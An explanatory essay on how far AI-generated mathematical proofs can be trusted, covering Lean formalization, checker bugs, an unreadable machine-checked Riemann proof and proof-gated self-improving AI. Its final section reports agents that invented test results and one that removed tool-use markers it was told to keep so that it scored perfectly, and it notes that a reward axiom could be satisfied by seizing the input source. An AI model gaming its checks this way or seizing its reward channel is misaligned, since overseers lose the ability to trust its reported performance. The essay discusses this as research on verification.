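Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the Chapter 6 theorem in 2016, was well placed to judge the new one. In comments that thezvi quotes, he presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". He thought checking the calculations might take him an afternoon, but he did not yet understand why anyone would have tried that approach. His opinion at that stage relied on the Lean file, so it should not count as a second check.

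The mathematician Levent Alpöge tried to reproduce the results with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable. He gave it the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported proofs of five of them, Chapters 4 to 8, within a day. He thought the two models had found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. A single mistake could therefore affect both proofs of that conjecture, and its chapter also has the least complete review. Each of the other four theorems would lack a valid proof only if two different arguments both failed.

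Other mathematicians soon published work related to the August theorems. Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not sofic, which means roughly that no finite sets of permutations can imitate it arbitrarily well. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to produce a different source of examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and built more examples. People who reuse a method have to understand at least part of it and may find a flaw. But their work may not involve the doubtful step, as happened with the gap in the classification of finite simple groups, which went unnoticed for a long time.

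A separate proof may confirm only part of the original result. OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture with an infinite family of groups. Zhou, working independently and with help from an OpenAI model, found a pair of groups that also disproves it. The disproof therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's argument alone, but the claim that an infinite family exists still does.

Chapter 7 has the most direct support. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the closest vector problem asks which of them is nearest to a given point. OpenAI proved that in n dimensions it is hard even to find a lattice point at most n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one. Song later proved hardness for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). In 1,000 dimensions, those factors are about 1.02 and 2.4. Any method that always achieves the smaller factor also achieves the larger one, so if the looser task is hard,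 the stricter one is too.

Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions. But Song's theorem still needs its own correct proof, and if that proof borrows from OpenAI's, both proofs could contain the same mistake.

By late August the reference site MathWorld had also added the results to 11 of its entries. This shows that people had noticed the theorems, but an editor can add a theorem without checking its proof.

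### Formal, published and advertised claims

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims that a single result can involve. The formal theorem is the statement in the Lean file. The published theorem is the one that the manuscript states and argues for. The advertised achievement is what the announcement leads people to believe the company has done. People who know the subject have to compare the formal theorem with the published one and judge whether the published one justifies the announcement.

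The reviewers of Chapter 5 accepted its theorem but questioned how OpenAI presented it. The chapter proves that any formula for the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix, must have size at least on the order of n⁴/log n. Its general tools were well known, and the new part was a construction that made them work on this problem. The reviewers wanted the manuscript to separate the new result from the older method, and a formal proof could not have shown whether it did.

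The gap was wider for the Navier–Stokes equations. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, says the published theorem allows a smoothly varying outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published material put limits on the claim that the announcement had left out. The theorem is a major result, but someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought it covered more.

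### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). With so many attempts, even a careful check can pass a noticeable number of errors. Suppose the model produced wrong solutions to 3,600 of the problems and OpenAI's checks passed 1% of them. The collection would then contain 36 wrong results, almost a tenth of the total.

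When OpenAI released 722 AI-written math manuscripts, it warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). A day later, it withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

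None of the three came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps such errors out. More than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a single random error would probably have been in one of those anyway.

Published counts of the papers with Lean code disagree. The Xena blog gives "around 45%" of the 722, or about 325, but later refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% if each had its own paper. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, write that Lean verified 162 papers. If 162 is instead the number of grouped results, it is 44% of the 372, and the two sources may nearly agree. This is a guess from the arithmetic, because neither source describes its counting method.

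Having Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean has checked the main theorem. In about 38 of the 290 cases (13%), the code does not state it. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The Xena blog's author considers the corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never said the code proved more. The author has the impression that the company released the collection before finishing some of the formal proofs. For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the formal statement with the written one by mid-November, though the author had no reason to expect mismatches.

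DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program verification, see the release as confirming it. Their argument that the withdrawals show automated proof to be fragile is weak, because the withdrawn papers had not been checked in Lean. They are more convincing about the shortage of readers. OpenAI says each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, while a mathematician may need days just to work out whether the definitions are the right ones.

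They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. The talk would show whether anyone at the company could explain the proof. It would not certify the proof, because the society accepts almost any reasonable talk.

It is not currently obvious whom to ask, because the papers name "OpenAI" as their author. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman complains about this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority and doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied its proof.

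### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, Scientific American reported that Lean had certified the proof, "which all but guarantees its correctness". That is reasonable for the theorem, but the certification doesn't cover the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written proof differs from the one Lean checked.

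They begin with a much easier theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the one the model had been given was wrong.

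This can happen whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until some version passes. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed. Competition may leave little time to compare the code with the written proof afterwards. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a version that people can follow.

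In the Navier–Stokes proof, one difference is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F on a torus (a flat square with its opposite edges joined) and a second function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. It bounds the second function's first m derivatives using derivatives of F. The written version uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The reason becomes clear if F is written as a sum of waves. For a wave of frequency k, undoing the rate of change can multiply its size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another |k|^m. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F divides it by |k|^(m+4), which leaves

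|k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = |k|^(−3)

In two dimensions, these terms have a finite sum over all frequencies. The Lean proof uses a sum of terms that shrink like |k|^(−4), so it needs one more derivative. The written argument looks correct if the earlier bound it cites holds, but Lean has checked only the weaker estimate. The weaker estimate is enough for the main theorem because F has derivatives of every order.

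The other, larger difference is in how the proofs show that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. Rearranging the Lean bound does not give the written one, so the Lean proof would not have exposed an error in the written bound.

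Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they record no reply from OpenAI. The company could reply that it describes its files as formalizations of the "results" in the paper, which does not commit it to following the same argument. The mismatch hardly affects confidence in the theorem, but it matters to a mathematician who uses the paper's Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, because Lean has not checked that lemma in the form the paper gives.

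Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because some texts define things that may not exist. An author might refer to the smallest number with some property when no number has it. A standard Lean function then returns 0, and Lean can accept a proof about the non-existent number. Their result covers all possible texts, so a careful reader can still compare one particular paper with its Lean version.

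Using other AI systems for that comparison has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through the formalized statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

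## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof has no written version that the Lean code could contradict. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

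### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend ζ to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point in a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these zeros are well understood. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, which puts them all on one line.

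The positions of the zeros limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

### The release and the first checks

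Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of code in 14 parts. Volunteers counted 175,187 files, which contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. One of the five headline theorems is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge calls this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

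The note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same points to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. According to Maier, Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but he did not publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

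The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation for the timing. His motives matter less because the proof is machine-checked, so no one has to take his word for it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled it next, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Sutherland then put the proof through several checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the times at which his checks finished on 20 November:

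| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's own kernel, file by file | No rejections |
| 19:05 | The checker nanoda, on the whole proof | Accepted |
| 21:19 | The checker con-leche, on the whole proof | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Con-leche's comparison of the theorems with Mathlib's statements | All five match |
| About 21:55 | The checker lean4lean, file by file | No rejections |

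Two slower checks were still running that night. One applied Lean's own kernel to the whole proof in a single run, and the other was the last stage of Comparator, a tool that compares a proof with the statement it is supposed to prove. In their announcement the next day, the communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the whole proof. But Maier listed the kernel's run as unfinished on the morning of 22 November. Perhaps someone else had completed such a run, or perhaps the communities meant the file-by-file check.

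The announcement followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published on the Xena blog eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

Buzzard's warning example is a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zero. A Lean expert would notice that mistake in two lines of code. Other statements take far longer to check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

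The Riemann hypothesis is a single line in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number s and reads

if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Since n starts at 0, the second condition excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give ζ some value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

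A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll described this part of the library in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. They also used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences with a fixed step. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof.

Volunteers soon produced a way to avoid relying on the definition of ζ at all. They combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n. Then for every n above 5,040,

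σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. This statement uses only divisors, logarithms and one constant. Someone who doubts Mathlib's version of ζ can read it instead, then rely on the published proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the code compile?

Lean checks a proof as it compiles the code, so the code is not evidence until someone has compiled it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

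Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same exported file, which contains the proof in Lean's basic logical language. A build isolated from the network and the rest of the machine also produced that file. These builds make it very unlikely that a faulty computer or a doctored file explains the result, but they are not independent checks, because a bug in Lean would affect them all.

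Sutherland published the exported file, so others can check the proof without compiling anything, but they need about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have. Larger proofs will be harder to check this way. Lean users already have one project of more than 50 million lines and have proposed libraries of more than a billion, which the separate checkers cannot yet handle.

### Does the code prove that statement?

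A dishonest or confused author could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to something easier to prove. The author might change a definition in a private copy of Mathlib, or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement but no proof and relies only on Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each checked that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, including every definition it depends on. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official ones. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

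The list of things a person has to read is therefore about as short as the one for auditing Flyspeck. Programs did most of the other work an auditor would have had to do.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Breitner recalls that users found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years. But in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumar published his false disproof of the Collatz conjecture three days after Lean's developers released the fix for Hulin's bug.

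Kumar's disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that two unrelated bugs made this possible. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part, but a different bug made it accept a kind of expression it should have rejected. The disproof put an expression of that kind in the part that Lean's kernel did not check.

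Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI he used had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Independent checkers protect less against deliberate errors than against accidental ones. If two checkers each miss 1% of accidental errors, independently of each other, only one error in 10,000 will pass both. But an author who knows of a bug in each checker can build one false proof that exploits both, however rare the bugs are. De Moura advises continuing to use separate checkers but making sure they are up to date.

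The checkers of the Riemann proof read the exported file, which cannot run code, so a malicious program hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them. A false proof could have passed every checker only by exploiting flaws in their rules, either one they all shared or different ones in different checkers.

### Paulson's doubts about second checkers

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which appeared two days before de Moura's account. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Such checking requires Lean to keep a complete record of every proof, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either.

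De Moura's account contains part of an answer to Paulson, though it does not mention him. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. Lean's release notes also describe bugs that could have let an invalid proof past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda too.

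In Selsam's cases, the second checker would have stopped a bad proof. That is what a user needs to know, even though Paulson could reply that these bugs came from a deliberate search and that no second checker had yet saved anyone from a false theorem.

Paulson's other argument, for smaller kernels, seems stronger. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for many ways of defining data, and the Collatz bug was in the code for one of them. HOL Light and similar systems take more work because they start from a few basic principles and derive the rest, but a mistake in the derived parts cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

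HOL Light is less well protected against a dishonest author, as the secretly altered Flyspeck lemma showed. The auditor's remedy was to replay a record of every step in another system. Paulson compared keeping such a record to carrying a spare car, but it is worth the memory it uses when nobody has reason to trust the author.

Lean's developers now test proof checkers in the Kernel Arena, which runs each one on a collection of invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many they wrongly accept. It had 36 checkers by December. This directly measures the false-pass rate, which nobody had measured for Hales's referees. The collection covers only the kinds of invalid proof that someone has thought to include, so a checker with a perfect score could still have an undiscovered bug.

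### The checker that Claude wrote

Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), it is the first Lean checker written in Lean to have such a proof.

The proof translates Lean's logic into set theory. Every statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. The theorem about con-leche shows that whatever con-leche accepts fits this translation, so it can never accept a proof of 0 = 1. This protects against programming mistakes in con-leche and against flaws in Lean's logic, as long as the set theory is consistent.

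If Lean is consistent, its proof of the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the hypothesis is true, although consistency does not usually guarantee this for a theorem. If the hypothesis were false, some number above 5,040 would break Robin's inequality, and a long enough calculation would confirm it. Lean could then prove both that the inequality holds for every number above 5,040 and that it fails for this one, which would be a contradiction.

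Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, compared Lean's logic with ordinary set theory plus an axiom that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. They found that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no logical reason to reject a Lean proof of such a statement.

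De Moura says Claude wrote con-leche and its proof "under heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner. So Claude helped produce the Riemann proof and also wrote one of the programs that checked it. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This overlap would be a serious problem if Claude had only read the Riemann proof and approved it, because a model may share the blind spots of whatever wrote the work.

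Con-leche, though, is a fixed program that applies fixed rules, so a mistaken belief of Claude's about number theory cannot affect its verdict. A flaw in the program could affect it, whether accidental or planted. But the proof that con-leche is reliable had to pass Lean's official kernel, which Claude did not write. To hide a flaw, Claude would also have had to get an invalid proof past that kernel, or prove a theorem about con-leche that guaranteed less than it appeared to.

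Breitner's supervision matters most for that second possibility, because a person has to judge whether the theorem about con-leche means what its developers claim. We can't tell from the phrase "heavy supervision" how much of the code he read, but his own account is better evidence of what he understood. In July he explained to Claude an earlier design in which the checker would justify each step in set theory as it went along. He worked on it for several weeks, identified why it would always be too slow, and gave it up. That would have been hard to do if he had approved Claude's output without reading it.

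The version of con-leche supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the Riemann proof because it did not support one kind of definition the proof uses. A newer version supports that kind of definition and accepted the proof. With an ordinary checker, people might reasonably suspect that someone had loosened a rule to let a famous theorem through. Con-leche's reliability proof guards against this if it covers the new rule.

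A second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. Breitner made it with AI, then used a separate tool to prove that it follows the same method. It protects against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program, but it doesn't independently check con-leche's logic.

Someone who still distrusts Claude's involvement can ignore both. Lean's official kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, accepted the whole proof. Lean4lean also accepted every file, but this is weaker evidence because it copies the official kernel's treatment of definitions and had the same Collatz bug. A false proof would therefore have needed at least one undiscovered bug in the official kernel and another in nanoda, after people had spent months using AI to look for such bugs.

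Without con-leche, the weak point would be Lean's logic itself. Ordinary checkers all apply the same rules, so a contradiction in the rules would affect every one of them, and adding more checkers could not remove that risk. Con-leche's proof addresses it.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three results that Alpöge and his collaborators had announced, ordering them by how "digested" they were.

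The most digested proof shows that an idealised fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds when no outside force acts on it, and people can read it. The next most digested proves the same kind of result for the Navier–Stokes equations, again without the outside force that OpenAI's September theorem allowed. Tao calls the paper technically readable, and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. It uses a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close by. The Riemann proof is the least digested because it exists only in Lean.

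Tao ranks the three results by how much mathematicians can learn from each one now. All three have Lean proofs, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain they are.

The machine-checked proof had passed its main checks although nobody could read it, while a proof that people could read, announced the same day, was soon in doubt. Ravi Vakil of Stanford had posted this second proof, a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the leading number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

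Just knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful. A mathematician whose theorem begins "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" can now delete the assumption without understanding Alpöge's proof. Just knowing the answer is less useful for the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) had argued in September that settling it would hardly change how people model the weather, because they already know from experience how well their simulations work. On that view, most of the problem's value lies in the methods developed to solve it. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

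The Riemann hypothesis could lose some of that value too. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes an interview in which Sutherland said there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details". Alpöge expects people to greatly simplify the argument, and he plans a proper account of it. Tao thought it would help that mathematicians can question a human author, which they can't do for OpenAI's October papers. But Alpöge could not yet explain large parts of the proof to them.

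Friedman's standard in Proofs and Prompts is that knowing a theorem is true requires studying its proof. By that standard, nobody yet knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. This seems too strict as a general account of knowledge, because most people who use a theorem have never studied its proof. But it does describe the knowledge a number theorist would still need to extend the proof.

### Why a day was enough

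Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong. If one in 1,000 is right, no referee's approval is strong enough on its own to make a person 99% confident in a claimed proof. That would take evidence about 100,000 times as likely to appear if the proof is correct as if it is wrong.

A proof assistant can supply evidence that a proof is correct, because proofs usually fail at a step that doesn't follow, and a working kernel rejects any such step. Two risks remained: the formal theorem might not have stated the Riemann hypothesis, and a bug might have let a bad step through. Comparing the theorem with Mathlib's statement addressed the first risk, and running several checkers addressed the second. Nobody can quantify either risk exactly, but neither grows just because a proof is too long to read.

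People had also done most of the slow work before 20 November. Number theorists had written and vetted the definition of ζ, others had built on it, and Lean's developers had spent the summer finding and fixing bugs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a theorem needs discussion and reuse. The library that defines the statement of Alpöge's theorem had been through much of that, though the proof itself had been through none.

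A proof of the Hodge conjecture would be a harder case, even if it were the same length and passed the same checkers just as quickly. Someone would still have to decide whether more than 10,000 lines of definitions stated the right conjecture, which would probably take more than a day, even if the checkers could finish within one.

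## Requiring a proof before a successor is built

Mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because programs could check every step. An AI developer could similarly refuse to build the next model until a proof assistant accepts a proof that the training recipe is sound. People would then have to judge only what the proof states and assumes.

### The Gödel machine

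*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical AI that follows such a rule. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now is better than carrying on unchanged. If the search succeeds, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

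The designer has to define "better" exactly. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step, T is the last step, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms describing its hardware, its initial program, its costs and rewards, and how its surroundings may respond.

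If the machine stays unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better replacement later. A proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine won't adopt a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

A Gödel machine also has to ignore any change it cannot prove is an improvement. Engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but could not prove, which weakens Schmidhuber's argument that this restriction should not worry us because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the machine can reason about probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not stop it from working. The practical difficulty is getting a good enough mathematical model of a complex learning system, and then finding a proof.

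A proof could also be valid even though the successor does not do what people wanted. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two input bits are both 1. The reward does not depend on why the bits are 1, so a program that took control of whatever sends them could provably earn more.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher has to show that the new one will act well on the proofs it finds. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with this and called it the Löbian obstacle.

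Suppose an AI, A, reasons in a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. A considers building B, a successor that follows the same rule. A can prove from B's design that B will take an action only if T proves the action is safe. A still has to infer "the action is safe" from "T proves the action is safe".

For a single proof this is easy, because A can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. But B would be of little use if A had to work out all of B's actions in advance, so A needs a general principle. If □φ means "T proves φ", the principle is

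□φ → φ

where φ says that some action is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only if it can already prove φ. To see why, take any action, however dangerous. Let φ say that it is safe, and suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. A method of Kurt Gödel's produces a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it does, because it can verify the proof step by step. L then gives φ, so T proves φ too.
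3. T can go through the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
5. Step 4 is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
6. T can verify that proof, so it proves □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

T has now proved that the dangerous action is safe. If T could prove the principle for every action, it would prove every action safe, so its proofs would not be evidence of safety.

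An AI that relies on T cannot give blanket approval to a successor that also relies on T, but this does not show that B is dangerous. An AI could approve B if it relied on T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. But B could then approve only a successor weaker than itself. An AI that started with ten such added principles would use them up in ten generations.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial ways around this. One uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which accepts the next one's proofs. Without a restriction, the first system could copy its own proofs into the second and so come to accept its own, which leads back to Löb's contradiction. They therefore made the nth system accept the next one's proofs only if n does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. T can check this for each n but cannot prove it for all n at once, which blocks the copying. The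 drawback is that the first system proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe.

The other method uses a counter with an unspecified starting value that falls by one with each successor. People outside the system can show that the counter may start as high as they like, but it is unclear what the number would mean to the AI.

Nik Weaver took a more practical approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He suggested, among other things, forbidding the successor to act, so that it only helps with proofs. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes changing the logic instead. Several standard models of knowledge and belief contain the rules that Löb's argument needs, and the paper offers two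 alternatives that avoid the argument's conclusion.

The obstacle matters most if AI systems approve their own successors for many generations. People can accept T on other grounds, much as they accept the set theory behind con-leche's reliability proof. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, would prefer to study powerful AI with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that does not change. That seems the better place to start, because developers can choose to keep that part fixed.

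### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change to an AI on programming problems instead of requiring a proof that the change was beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for example, may help one coding agent and confuse another.

The system began with a single agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some code that let it run commands and edit files. The model never changed. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied the logs of its own test results, then proposed and made a change to its code. The new agent joined an archive if it compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive could become the next parent, though the system favoured high scorers with few descendants.

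The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems with the original code and 59.5% with the improved code.

Li, Li and Li (2026) collected the published comparisons in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*. The best SWE-bench score was 39% when the original agent made all the changes, and 23% when the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. The best agent's ancestry included two changes that temporarily lowered performance. A Gödel machine could have made those changes only by proving that they would lead to better performance later.

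The drawback was a loss of assurance. Li and colleagues note that only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. A simple test caught that kind of damage, but subtler damage is harder to detect. With 200 test problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A 30-point gain is far too large to be luck, but a change that made the agent 2 points worse could easily look like an improvement.

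In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in which the model invented test results without running any tests. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the model wrote the markers itself, a checking program counted the result as invented. After only two changes, one new agent got the perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. Another partly solved the real problem and scored 1.67. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the wrong agent, but a person who read the code change could see the cheating.

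Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, though with different models. The 56.7% result comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Descendants' productivity is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted to measure, but it is still measured by test scores.

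Wu and colleagues propose something between testing and proof. Their method limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, however many changes an AI proposes. If the limit is 5%, the kth change has to pass a test with an error rate of at most

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The allowed error rate is 2.5% for the first change, about 0.8% for the second and about 0.05% for the tenth. The rates never add up to more than 5%, so an AI cannot succeed just by trying again. In a simulation where the system adopted any change that looked better on eight problems, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was no improvement.

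This protection requires a lot of testing. By one formula in the paper, about 260 fresh problems are enough to confirm a real 30-point gain at the 2.5% significance level nine times out of ten, but a 2-point gain needs about 59,000. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, and it fails if the AI can alter the tests or the program that applies them.

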